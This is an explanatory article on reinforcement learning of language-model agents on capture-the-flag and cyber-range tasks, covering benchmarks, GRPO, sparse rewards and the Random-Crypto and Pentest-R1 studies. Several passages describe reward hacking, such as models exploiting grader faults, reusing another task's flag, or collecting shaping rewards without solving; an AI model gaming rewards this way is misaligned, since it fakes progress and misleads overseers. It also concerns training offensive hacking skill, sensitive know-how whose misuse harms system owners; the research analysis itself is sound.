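# Reinforcement learning of language-model agents on capture-the-flag and cyber-range environments

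## What flags, cyber ranges and reward training are

Reinforcement learning on hacking exercises trains language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, to do computer-security work. The model attempts an exercise on an isolated machine by issuing commands and reading the output. A program checks whether the attempt succeeded, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour that led to success more likely. Most of the exercises are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the solver must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable program, file or service. A correct flag is good evidence that the solver found and exploited the weakness, so a program can grade the attempt by comparing two strings, without an expert judge.

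CTF challenges began as competition and teaching material for people, and from 2023 researchers also used them to test language models. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) noted in *NYU CTF Bench* that the challenges could also be used for training, with a model attempting them repeatedly and success serving as the signal for improving it.

In much of the work described as training on flags, researchers let a model attempt many challenges, keep the recordings in which it captured the flag, and train a model to imitate them. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. Here the flag is used to select the training data. In reinforcement learning proper, the model being trained makes the attempts itself and learns from its failures as well as its successes.

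### Challenges and flags

CTF competitions date back to the DEFCON hacker conference of 1993. In the attack-defence format, teams protect their own systems while breaking into their rivals'. In the Jeopardy format, each challenge stands alone and ends with a flag, which makes scoring by machine much easier. Language-model researchers have mostly adopted the Jeopardy format.

Jeopardy challenges usually fall into six categories. Cryptography challenges hide the flag behind a weak cipher or a sound one used badly. Forensics challenges supply evidence such as corrupted files or network recordings. In reverse engineering, the solver has to work out what a compiled program does, usually without its source code. In binary exploitation ("pwn" in competitors' slang), the solver uses a memory error in such a program to gain unauthorised access. Web challenges involve vulnerable websites. A miscellaneous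 category covers the rest, from mobile apps to data analysis.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) gives an example in which the solver receives the source files of a login page that asks for a one-time password. The files expose a username and password, and a bug in the code lets a visitor bypass the one-time password check. The solver's copy of the files contains a dummy flag. Only the live server holds the real one, so the solver has to carry out the attack to get it.

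Flags can be static or dynamic, and the difference matters more for training than for competitions. A static flag is set when the challenge is written. Zhuo and colleagues describe challenges that ship with a SHA-256 hash of the flag, which can confirm a correct answer without revealing it, and a small program that checks answers against the hash. A dynamic flag is generated only when the challenge starts, so each attempt can have a different one.

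A model can memorise a static flag. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got 9 tasks right. Seven of those took only a turn or two, which may just mean that the tasks were easy. In a stranger case, an agent working on one task used a web address from another task and returned the other task's flag. Turtayev and colleagues thought part of the benchmark had probably been in the models' training data, but they could not prove it. Fresh flags prevent a model from succeeding with memorised ones, but it can still use a remembered solution method or an environment exploit, which is a way to earn the reward through a fault in the task or its grader without the intended solution.

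### Containers, ranges and the harness

Researchers run challenges in containers, sealed software environments that a program can create, wipe and recreate in moments. They do this partly for safety. *InterCode* (2023), a framework for testing models on interactive coding, notes that the commands a challenge requires could do irreversible damage on a real system. Containers also make challenges repeatable. Old challenges often depend on outdated software, so Shao and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand and packaged the right versions with each. Zhang and colleagues attached a working solution script to every task and ran the scripts automatically to confirm that each task was still solvable. Such checks matter for training because a broken challenge fails on every attempt, giving the same results as one that is too hard.

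A cyber range is an isolated network of real or emulated machines, larger than a CTF challenge and built for practising attack and defence. The instructions for a typical CTF challenge include the target's address, but an attacker on a range may first have to discover which machines exist, then use what they find on one to reach the next. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) uses a setup somewhere between the two, in which an agent on an attacker's machine works on CTF targets in isolated virtualised environments and gets partial credit for incomplete solutions. Network simulators, which replace the machines with a simplified model, take even less computing power to run and have a separate literature.

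A language model on its own only produces text. The agent harness is the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns their output. In Zhang and colleagues' harness, the model reads its memory and writes a response containing one command, then the harness runs the command and adds the result to memory. The memory held the original instructions and the last three exchanges, and a run on a whole task lasted at most 15 rounds. Shao and colleagues gave their models more tools, including a decompiler, a flag checker and a way to give up. A rollout is one attempt at one task, and a trajectory is the full record of that attempt, including the model's reasoning, its commands and the environment's output.

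Changing the harness can greatly change how many tasks a model solves, even without training. Turtayev and colleagues first used a basic harness that allowed 10 actions and cut each reply to 500 characters. With ten attempts per task, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 43 of 85 high-school tasks. With a better harness, 30 turns and a second model (o1-preview) to draw up a plan, GPT-4o-based agents solved 81 of the 85 in five attempts. They solved four fewer tasks when limited to 10 turns, and eight fewer without a feature that kept the commands well formed. Comparing a model before and after training therefore means little unless the harness stays the same.

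### The three test suites

Three collections of challenges recur through this research.

| Suite | Source and level | Tasks released | Usable tasks | Guide to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | picoCTF, high school | 100 | 91 | Its makers averaged 3.5 minutes a task |
| NYU CTF Bench | CSAW competitions, university | 200 | 192 | Points from 1 to 500, set by the challenge writers |
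| Cybench | Four competitions, professional | 40 | 40 | Fastest human team needed from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes |

The usable sizes come from Zhuo and colleagues, who dropped tasks they could not set up. Turtayev and colleagues kept 85 InterCode-CTF tasks, while Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a packaged version of the same suite, keeps 78 because the other 22 need internet access. Scores from different papers therefore don't always cover the same tasks. The suites are also small and unevenly split across categories. Each Cybench task is worth 2.5 percentage points, and 16 of the 40 are cryptography while only 2 are binary exploitation. The 91-task version of InterCode-CTF has only 2 web tasks.

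Open models, whose weights anyone can download and train further, performed poorly at first. In 2023, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues presented InterCode-CTF in full in *Language Agents as Hackers*. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks, but they could not get Vicuna-13B or StarChat-16B to write commands that the harness could reliably read. Shao and colleagues gave Mixtral and LLaMA five tries at each of their 200 challenges, and neither model solved any. On Cybench in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x22B solved 3 of 40 tasks each, and Llama 3 70B solved 2. Some of these failures came from difficulty using tools rather than a lack of security knowledge, since Mixtral and LLaMA had no built-in support for tool calls.

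By the summer of 2025, when the first training results appeared, the baseline was higher but very uneven. Zhuo and colleagues tested these untrained open models with three attempts per task. The number after each Qwen3 model is its size in billions of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. The task counts in brackets are rounded.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (91) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 tasks |
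|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8% (38) | 1.6% (3) | 5.0% (2) | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4% (55) | 2.6% (5) | 12.5% (5) | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% (60) | 4.7% (9) | 5.0% (2) | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82.5% (75) | 6.2% (12) | 27.5% (11) | 30.3% |

The last column pools all the tasks, so NYU CTF Bench makes up almost 60% of it. The 32-billion-parameter model solved about 22 more high-school tasks than the 8-billion one, six more university tasks and no more professional ones. The 14-billion model solved three more Cybench tasks than the 32-billion one, but on a suite of 40 that could easily be luck.

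### Three ways to learn from attempts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given examples. In this field the examples are trajectories, usually from a stronger model called the teacher. The model being trained is called the student. The teacher may have had help from writeups, which are participants' published accounts of how they solved a challenge. SFT does not require that the examples work. For example, Cyber-Zero, another project from August 2025, took its trajectories from simulated terminals, without confirming them on a running machine.

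Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds a check. The researchers sample many trajectories, throw away those that did not end in the right flag, and run SFT on the rest. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the objective in a form that makes the link to reinforcement learning visible. Training maximises the sum, over successful trajectories τ, of

μ(τ) · R(τ) · log π(τ)

where μ(τ) is how often the trajectory turns up in the data, R(τ) is its reward and π(τ) is the probability that the model in training gives to it. With a reward of 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, every failure drops out of the sum and every success counts equally. Ordinary SFT is the case in which every example has a reward of +1, whatever it achieved.

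Zhuo and colleagues call rejection-sampling fine-tuning a simple policy improvement algorithm, where "policy" means the model's way of choosing actions. If the model generates the data itself and succeeds on a task with probability p, the trajectories kept for training follow the distribution π(τ)R(τ)/p, where π(τ) is the model's own distribution and the reward R(τ) is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A student that matched this distribution perfectly would solve the task every time. Real training falls well short of that because one set of parameters has to serve all tasks, but the first small step still moves in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. This is because the gradient of the objective at the starting model is the average of R(τ)∇log π(τ), which equals ∇p by a standard identity. Following this gradient is the most basic policy-gradient method in reinforcement learning.

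The argument weakens when a teacher supplies the trajectories. The student then moves towards the teacher's successes, which may be very different from anything it would do itself, and the identity no longer applies. The large advantage is that the amount of data depends on the teacher's success rate instead of the student's, so a student that almost never captures a flag can still have plenty to learn from.

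In online reinforcement learning, the current model makes a batch of attempts, a program scores them, the algorithm updates the model, and the updated model makes the next batch. The score is a verifiable reward, meaning that a program computes it from the outcome without a human or model judge. Because the attempts come from the latest version of the model, the training data reflect its current abilities. The algorithm can also learn from failures, by lowering the probability of the actions that led to them. This method requires running thousands of live challenges during training, and the model must sometimes succeed on its own.

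### GRPO, worked for eight attempts

A common algorithm for the online loop is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced for mathematical problems. Some older algorithms train a second model to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO instead lets the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. For a group of G attempts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt i is

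Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is here the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

If an agent attempts one challenge eight times and captures the flag once, the average reward is 1/8, or 0.125. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation for k successes in G attempts is √(k(G−k))/G, which gives √7/8, or about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets (0 − 0.125)/0.33, about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero. If four of the eight attempts had succeeded, each success would have received only +1, so a success counts for more when it is rare. GRPO in this form is imprecise on long tasks because it marks down every command in a failed trajectory by the same amount, even if thirty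 were sensible and only one was a mistake.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, and so are the average and the standard deviation, so the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero. The model learns nothing from the task in that round, even if one attempt came close to succeeding. It also learns nothing if all eight attempts succeed.

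Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the update from one group equals the standard deviation of its rewards, σ, times the difference between the average direction that favours the successes and the average direction that favours the failures. The strength of the update therefore depends on σ, which is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, 0.33 when one in eight succeeds, and 0 when all succeed or all fail.

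### When almost every attempt fails

A reward is sparse when the model earns it so rarely that most attempts provide no training signal. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate per attempt | Group of 8 has a success | Group of 64 has a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
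| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |

At a success rate of 1%, about twelve of every thirteen groups of eight attempts provide no learning signal. Getting one useful group takes roughly 100 attempts, which can mean about 4,000 commands at the limit of 40 turns per attempt that Zhuo and colleagues used. Larger groups are more likely to contain a success but require proportionately more attempts, so the number of flags per thousand attempts doesn't change. Bay and Yearick calculate that a task with a 5% success rate needs a group of 69 to get 95% of the learning signal of a very large group, compared with 11 for a task that the model solves half the time.

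Training needs tasks of middling difficulty, and a suite's average score does not show how many it has. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved 1.6% of NYU CTF Bench. If the model had a 1.6% chance of solving each task, about 12% of groups of eight attempts would contain a flag. The same average could also come from three tasks that the model always solves and 189 that it never solves. All attempts in a group would then have the same result, and the model would learn nothing from GRPO.

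Evidence from other subjects suggests that the loss occurs in practice. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and a model's relative performance over the course of training. Weaker models fail more problems to begin with, which explains part of this correlation, so it does not show by itself how much unanimous groups hurt training.

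The simplest remedy is to discard unanimous groups and sample more until the batch is full, which keeps groups with no signal out of the updates but doesn't recover the computing spent on them. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, generate problems by program and raise the difficulty whenever the model's success rate at the current level passes 90%, so that most problems stay within reach. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the advantage with +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, regardless of the rest of the group, so that even a group of eight failures pushes the model away from what it tried. This helps only if the model is then likely to try something better.

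Reward shaping instead rewards intermediate behaviour, such as a command that runs without error. Cybench suggests how much more signal this might provide. It splits each task into a series of questions, and o1-preview answered 46.8% of them correctly but captured only 10% of the flags when working without them. The questions also guided the model, so the gap overstates how much signal a shaped reward would add in unaided attempts. A model can also learn to collect rewards for intermediate steps without solving the task.

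### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt, and researchers often average it over several attempts to reduce noise. If a model has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the chance that k of those attempts, drawn at random, include a success is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this over the tasks gives Pass@k for the suite. The definition of an attempt varies a little between evaluations, and Inspect Evals, for example, allows three wrong flags by default before it ends a challenge.

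With the basic harness of Turtayev and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 tasks on the first attempt and 53 within ten attempts. If it had had the same 47% chance on every task, ten attempts would have solved practically all 85, so it must have had almost no chance on most of the 32 it left unsolved. A small open model showed the same pattern in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026). The model, a version of Gemma that fits in under 6 GB of memory, solved 25% of picoCTF tasks in one attempt and 41% in five. Equal chances across tasks would have given 76% in five.

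The gap between Pass@1 and Pass@k matters when judging training. GPT-4 could have gained 13 tasks at Pass@1 just by reliably solving tasks it already solved sometimes. That consistency would be useful, but a rise in Pass@k at a large k is better evidence that the model can solve something it previously could not.

### Four distances of transfer

A model that captures more flags after training may have learned general or narrow skills, and the test tasks determine which of these a result can show. It helps to distinguish four degrees of difference between the training and test tasks.

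The shortest distance a learned skill can transfer is to a new instance of a familiar problem. A vulnerability family is a group of tasks that share one kind of weakness but differ in names, files and values, and a program can generate as many of them as needed. A model that solves an unseen task from the family can't have relied on a memorised flag or file path, but it may still have memorised the steps of the solution. Transfer to a new vulnerability family is the next distance, because those steps no longer work and the model has to find a different weakness, perhaps with the same habits of inspection and testing.

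Zeng and colleagues ran a clean version of this second test outside security, using puzzles such as sorting and Sudoku instead of weaknesses. They trained on problems from up to 256 kinds of puzzle and tested on 2,500 problems from 50 kinds that the model had never seen. Scores on the unseen kinds rose as the number of training kinds grew. This suggests that variety in the training tasks matters for transfer, though solving puzzles without tools is very different from using a shell on a vulnerable machine.

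The third distance is a new category or suite, such as moving from cryptography to web challenges, or from a training archive to Cybench. Most published results test this distance because the three suites are readily available. These results are hard to interpret because a new suite changes the difficulty, style and mix of challenges all at once, and may still contain challenge families from the model's training.

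Attacking a whole network differs most from solving a CTF challenge. The attacker has to choose which machines to examine, keep track of passwords and footholds over a long run, and often work without any sign that a given machine has a weakness. A CTF challenge is guaranteed to have a flag that can be found, so a model trained only on such challenges has never had to decide that a target is not worth the effort.

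## Mid-2025: the first reinforcement learning on flags

In the summer of 2025, two research groups reported reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag challenges, both with open models of 8 billion parameters. A group in Budapest used cryptography puzzles that a program can generate without limit. A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used written walkthroughs of practice machines and then live tasks from InterCode-CTF. Models this small rarely capture flags, so both groups added reward shaping for intermediate behaviour.

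Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, call the Chinese project the first successful use of end-to-end online reinforcement learning for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). It is hard to be sure who was first, because that spring Katherine Li, a Stanford student, had written up CyAgent, a method for training an agent on Cybench, as a course project.

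### Puzzles from a generator

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, built Random-Crypto, a generator with 50 types of challenge. Challenges of the same type share a weakness, so each type is in effect a vulnerability family. The program picks a type, draws random settings such as the key, and encrypts a random flag. A language model then adds a back-story of up to 30 words. More than twenty of the types are classical ciphers or simple encodings, such as the Caesar cipher and Morse code. Most of the rest are misuses of modern cryptography, such as RSA keys made from small primes.

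A person can solve the easy types by hand in minutes. Medium ones need a short script, and hard ones need more specialised knowledge or tools. The researchers solved at least one challenge of every type themselves and reserved 50 checked challenges for testing. They did not check the 5,000 training challenges individually.

The model receives the puzzle as text and can run Python code up to four times. It has no server to attack and no files to search, so the setting is much narrower than a normal CTF harness. Running the model's code still carried some risk. When the model tried to list every possible six-character string, the container ran out of memory and crashed.

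Before training, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B solved 5 of the 50 test challenges with Python in at least one of eight attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 17 and its o3 solved 46, even though content filters cut some of o3's attempts short. Muzsai and colleagues then trained the Llama model with GRPO for about 250 steps, with eight attempts at each of four challenges per step, or roughly 8,000 attempts in all.

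### Rewards for form and for flags

The August 2025 revision of the paper by Muzsai and colleagues lists a reward of 1.0 for a correct flag, 0.5 for code that ran without error, 0.2 for a valid tool call, and 0.1 for an answer in the required format. An attempt could therefore receive 0.8 without finding the flag. In the first version, posted on 1 June, the reward for code that ran was 0.3.

Early in training, the model often wrote Python that could have found the flag, but stated a made-up flag before seeing the output, which ended the attempt. The reward table still gave 0.3 for a valid tool call and a well-formed answer, so the researchers deducted reward when an answer came straight after a tool call. They also instructed the model never to guess a flag it had not seen in a tool's output.

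The reported success rates show how much of the later improvement came from flags. Each reward's contribution to the average is its value multiplied by the share of attempts that earned it.

| Behaviour | Reward | Share of attempts, start → end | Contribution, start → end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 1.0 | 10% → 30% | 0.100 → 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Answer in the right format | 0.1 | 40% → 80% | 0.040 → 0.080 | 0.040 |
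| Valid tool call | 0.2 | 95% → 95% | 0.190 → 0.190 | 0 |
| Code runs without error | 0.5 | 39% → 56% | 0.195 → 0.280 | 0.085 |
| Total | | | 0.525 → 0.850 | 0.325 |

Solved challenges account for 0.200 of the 0.325 rise, or about 62%. With June's lower reward for running code, the share would be 69%. The rates are approximate and the calculation ignores the deduction for premature answers, so the share can only be estimated at roughly 60%. The model did learn to solve more challenges. But at the end of training, flags supplied only 0.30 of the 0.85 reward, and the rest, nearly two thirds, was for form.

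### Why only easy tasks

Muzsai and colleagues trained on 1,700 challenges, all from the easy level. In early experiments with harder ones, the model learned to collect the small rewards and got worse at solving problems.

This is unsurprising given how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard challenge fail, but four run their code cleanly and four do not. Under a flag-only reward, the group would have no effect on the model. With the extra rewards, the four clean attempts score 0.5 more than the others, so they receive an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as if four of the eight had found the flag. A reward of 0.05 for clean code would have had the same effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale.

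On hard tasks, then, nearly every update trains the agent on form at full strength. On easy tasks, more groups include a captured flag, and in those groups the 1.0 reward for the flag outweighs the other rewards. But the agent may learn only easy skills from them.

Hints are another way to help agents capture flags more often. Muzsai and colleagues compared three training runs: one with hints, one without, and a "curriculum" run that gave hints for the first 130 steps and withheld them for the last 121.

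### What the trained model could solve

The researchers report Pass@8 and Maj@8. Maj@8 is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least five of eight attempts, which makes it closer to a measure of reliability. The June and August versions of the paper give different results, so the table lists them separately. Each cell shows Pass@8, then Maj@8.

| Test | Before training | With hints | Without hints | Curriculum |
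|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-Crypto, easy tasks (June) | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.88 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.24 | 0.88 / 0.35 |
| Random-Crypto, probably all 50 tasks (August) | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.14 | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.90 / 0.14 |
| picoCTF, 8 tasks (June) | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.38 / 0.00 | 0.38 / 0.00 | 0.38 / 0.00 |
| picoCTF, 120 tasks (August) | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| AICrypto, 135 questions (August) | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.07 |

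The June scores on Random-Crypto are for the easy subset, which seems to contain 17 tasks. Every score in that row fits a count out of 17, and 1,700 training challenges would be 100 for each of 17 types. If the subset does contain 17 tasks, training with hints raised the number solved from 6 to 15.

The August text also mentions the easy subset, but its numbers don't match that subset. The baseline of 0.10 and 0.02 is the untrained model's score on all 50 test challenges, and no score on the subset's 17 challenges rounds to 0.90. The project page, *Random-Crypto* (2025), lists the same rise from 0.10 to 0.90 without naming a subset. The model most likely went from solving 5 of the 50 challenges to solving 45.

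The easy test tasks are of types the model practised, so success on them shows transfer to new instances of those types. If the model solved 45 of all 50 tasks, at least 28 of those were medium or hard tasks of types it had never trained on, and it nearly matched o3. That would be a large gain from 8,000 attempts at easy ciphers. A breakdown of the August score by difficulty would show whether this happened.

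Under either reading, the trained model was unreliable. With hints, its August Maj@8 was 0.14, or 7 of 50 tasks. Pass@8 can be high even when most attempts fail. For example, a model with a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt would have a Pass@8 of 0.94 but a Maj@8 of only 0.06.

The two versions also report different results for hints. In June, training without hints added one easy task, while training with them added nine. In August, all three methods reached almost the same Pass@8, and training without hints gave the best Maj@8, 12 tasks of 50 against 7. Each method was run only once, so the difference could come from chance or from other changes between the versions. The August results on picoCTF favour hints, so it is still unclear whether hints help.

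### Results outside Random-Crypto

In June the outside test consisted of eight picoCTF cryptography tasks that the model could read as plain text. The model solved two before training and three afterwards, whichever training method the researchers used, but one extra task is very weak evidence of improvement.

The August test used 120 picoCTF challenges. Training with hints or with the curriculum raised Pass@8 to 0.18, about 22 tasks. The results table implies a baseline of 0.07, about 8 tasks, but the text gives 0.10, or 12 tasks. Training without hints added about one task. The low scores partly reflect the limits of the agent's tools, because 95 of the challenges came with files it couldn't process efficiently, such as compiled programs and network recordings. The gain of 10 to 14 tasks on challenges written by other people is the best evidence in the study that the training taught something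 general. Muzsai and colleagues attribute the gain to more reliable use of Python, which would help with many kinds of puzzle.

For their last test, Muzsai and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions from *AICrypto* (2025), a cryptography benchmark that also includes proofs and CTF challenges. Curriculum training raised Pass@8 from 0.04 to 0.19, about 20 more questions out of 135, while the other two methods did not improve it. The researchers suggest that the curriculum made the model better at adapting to unfamiliar formats.

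All of these scores are far below chance. Each question had four to eight options. Even with eight options and one correct answer, random guessing would succeed at least once in eight tries 66% of the time. The models must have failed mostly by giving no usable answer, perhaps because they still had the prompt that asks for a flag. The rise to 0.19 may reflect better compliance with an odd format, but it is weak evidence of improvement in cryptography. AICrypto's CTF challenges would have been a more relevant test, since they usually require the solver to write a program.

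### Pentest-R1: learning from walkthroughs

Kong and colleagues wanted to train a model for longer attacks, in which each command depends on the results of the previous one. They started with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had built on Qwen3-8B and trained it with GRPO in two stages.

For the first stage, the researchers collected more than 500 public walkthroughs from sites such as Hack The Box and VulnHub, which provide vulnerable machines for practice. They used a program to extract the commands and outputs. A language model then generated a plausible thought to go before each command, and the researchers proofread the results. This gave them about 14,000 steps.

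In the first stage, the model received a walkthrough up to a certain step and wrote four candidates for the next thought and command. A program compared each candidate with what the expert had done. The second stage replaced the walkthroughs with live InterCode-CTF tasks, on which the model made four attempts of eight turns each.

| Stage | Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walkthroughs | Includes a block of reasoning | +0.3 |
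| Walkthroughs | Uses the right heading for the step | +0.3 |
| Walkthroughs | Gives the right step number | +0.2 |
| Walkthroughs | Matches the expert's command exactly | +1.0 |
| Walkthroughs | Comes close to the expert's command | 0.7 × similarity |
| Live tasks | Captures the flag | +1.0 |
| Live tasks | Issues a valid command that runs | +0.1 |
| Live tasks | Issues a malformed or failed command | −0.1 |
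| Live tasks | Ends with a wrong flag | −0.2 |

The similarity score is the Jaccard index, the number of elements that two commands share divided by the number that appear in either. If they share four of six elements, the index is 0.67 and the reward is 0.47. An index of 0.5 or less gives no reward.

The first stage rewards the model for output that resembles an expert's, without running any commands or involving a flag. A different command that would have worked equally well gets no credit for accuracy, while a useless command in the right form with the right step number gets 0.8 of a possible 1.8. Kong and colleagues call this offline reinforcement learning, though in practice it is close to imitation. It differs from supervised fine-tuning because the model generates the candidates itself and learns to avoid the worse ones.

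### Eight harmless commands

In the live stage, an attempt's reward is the sum of the rewards from its turns. The small rewards for valid commands matter a good deal because, at a success rate of 10% per attempt, only 34% of groups of four attempts include a captured flag.

The sums can favour the wrong attempts, as a made-up group of four shows.

| Attempt | Calculation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
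| One valid command, then the flag | 0.1 + 1.0 | 1.1 | +1.29 |
| Eight valid commands, no flag | 8 × 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.59 |
| Seven failed commands, then the flag | −0.7 + 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.59 |
| Four valid and four failed commands, no flag | 0.4 − 0.4 | 0.0 | −1.29 |

An attempt with eight valid commands that achieve nothing receives 73% of the reward for a quick capture. GRPO would encourage that attempt and discourage the third attempt, which found the flag after a run of errors. An agent that issues seven valid commands before capturing the flag receives 1.7, more than it would for a quick capture. Some work in 2026 added bonuses for efficiency.

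Some evidence suggests that the trained model did not simply learn to pad its attempts. On Cybench it used 1.64 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), 31% fewer than the untrained model's 2.39 million. But most of these were reasoning tokens, so the total is weak evidence of how many pointless commands it issued. InterCode-CTF's tasks are also fairly easy, and frequent captures would have limited the damage.

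### The ablation in tasks

Kong and colleagues tested the model on Cybench and on AutoPenBench, a suite for penetration testing. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) has 33 tasks, 22 with textbook weaknesses and 11 with publicly known vulnerabilities in real software. In each task, the agent works from a separate machine and has to find its target on a small network before attacking it to capture a hidden flag. Gioacchini and colleagues divided each task into milestones so that an agent can get credit for partial progress. Their own autonomous agent captured 7 of the 33 flags (21%).

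An ablation removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The flag counts below use Pass@3, and "guided" means the model also received Cybench's intermediate questions.

| Training | AutoPenBench flags (33) | AutoPenBench subtasks | Cybench flags (40) | Cybench flags, guided (40) | Cybench subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% (1) | 29.7% | 7.5% (3) | 2.5% (1) | 28.4% |
| SFT on walkthroughs | 3.0% (1) | 23.7% | 7.5% (3) | 2.5% (1) | 20.0% |
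| GRPO on walkthroughs | 9.1% (3) | 33.8% | 12.5% (5) | 5.0% (2) | 35.2% |
| GRPO on live tasks | 9.1% (3) | 30.0% | 10.0% (4) | 7.5% (3) | 30.6% |
| Both GRPO stages | 24.2% (8) | 33.4% | 15.0% (6) | 15.0% (6) | 42.8% |

The full method raised the model from 1 to 8 tasks on AutoPenBench and from 3 to 6 on Cybench. Supervised fine-tuning on the expert walkthroughs added no flags and lowered the subtask scores, whereas GRPO on the same material added two flags on each suite, though that is a small margin.

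Kong and colleagues argue that the two stages reinforce each other. The AutoPenBench results support this: each stage alone added two solved tasks, and both together added seven. On Cybench, the stages added two and one separately and three together, which is just the sum of their separate gains. Some of the combined model's advantage may also come from having received more training than either single-stage model. The ablation doesn't test supervised fine-tuning followed by training on live tasks, which would show whether the first stage needs reinforcement learning.

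Live practice seems to have helped the model finish attacks more than progress further through them. The model completed 33.8% of AutoPenBench's subtasks and captured 3 flags after the walkthrough stage, compared with 33.4% and 8 flags after both stages. Part of the gain in flags could come from submitting them more carefully. Kong and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B's runs ended early because it submitted wrong flags, and their live reward penalised that mistake.

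### How much could be chance

*Pentest-R1* gives no confidence intervals, but its task counts are enough to calculate rough 95% intervals with Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The trained model's 8 successes in 33 AutoPenBench tasks give an interval of 13% to 41%, and its 6 in 40 Cybench tasks give 7% to 29%. The untrained model's intervals are 1% to 15% on AutoPenBench and 3% to 20% on Cybench, so the two models' intervals overlap on both suites, though only slightly on AutoPenBench.

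Because both models attempted the same tasks, a fairer test compares only the tasks where their results differ. If the trained model still solved the one AutoPenBench task that the base model had solved, then seven results changed and all seven improved. Seven changes would all go in the same direction by chance 1.6% of the time. On Cybench, three changes in the same direction would occur by chance 25% of the time. The AutoPenBench gain is therefore probably real, but the Cybench gain could easily be noise.

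Even the AutoPenBench calculation is a little generous, because it treats the tasks as independent. Three of them are variants of the same path-traversal weakness, and two pairs of scanning tasks differ mainly in whether a service uses its standard port, so a model that learns one trick can start solving several tasks at once. These calculations also leave out the variation between training runs, which could be large with such small groups.

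The comparisons with bigger models are less reliable. Pentest-R1 completed 8 AutoPenBench tasks, one more than GPT-4o and one fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning. Those margins are smaller than the effect of turning on extended reasoning, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 6 tasks to 9 and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 5 to 3.

On Cybench, Kong and colleagues gave their model three attempts per task and reported that it tied for first place with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 6 of 40 tasks. But the scores they list for seven older models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, are identical to those Zhang and colleagues obtained with a single attempt. With three attempts, GPT-4o had solved 7 tasks. The list also omits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 7 in one attempt. The 8-billion-parameter model came impressively close to these systems but did not match the best published results.

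### Possible overlap with Cybench

Hack The Box ran Cyber Apocalypse 2024, one of the four competitions that supplied Cybench's challenges, and is also a main source of the walkthroughs in Pentest-R1's first stage. If any walkthrough covered a Cybench challenge, the model could have practised the solution before the test. Kong and colleagues do not report checking for this overlap.

Direct duplicates between the walkthroughs and Cybench may be rare, because the walkthroughs describe multi-step attacks on practice machines, while Cybench's tasks are competition challenges. But Hack The Box published its competition challenges in 2024, well before the study, and a collection of public walkthroughs could include some of their solutions. The ablation cannot rule this out, because training on walkthroughs alone accounts for two of the three extra Cybench tasks, while training on live tasks alone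 added only one.

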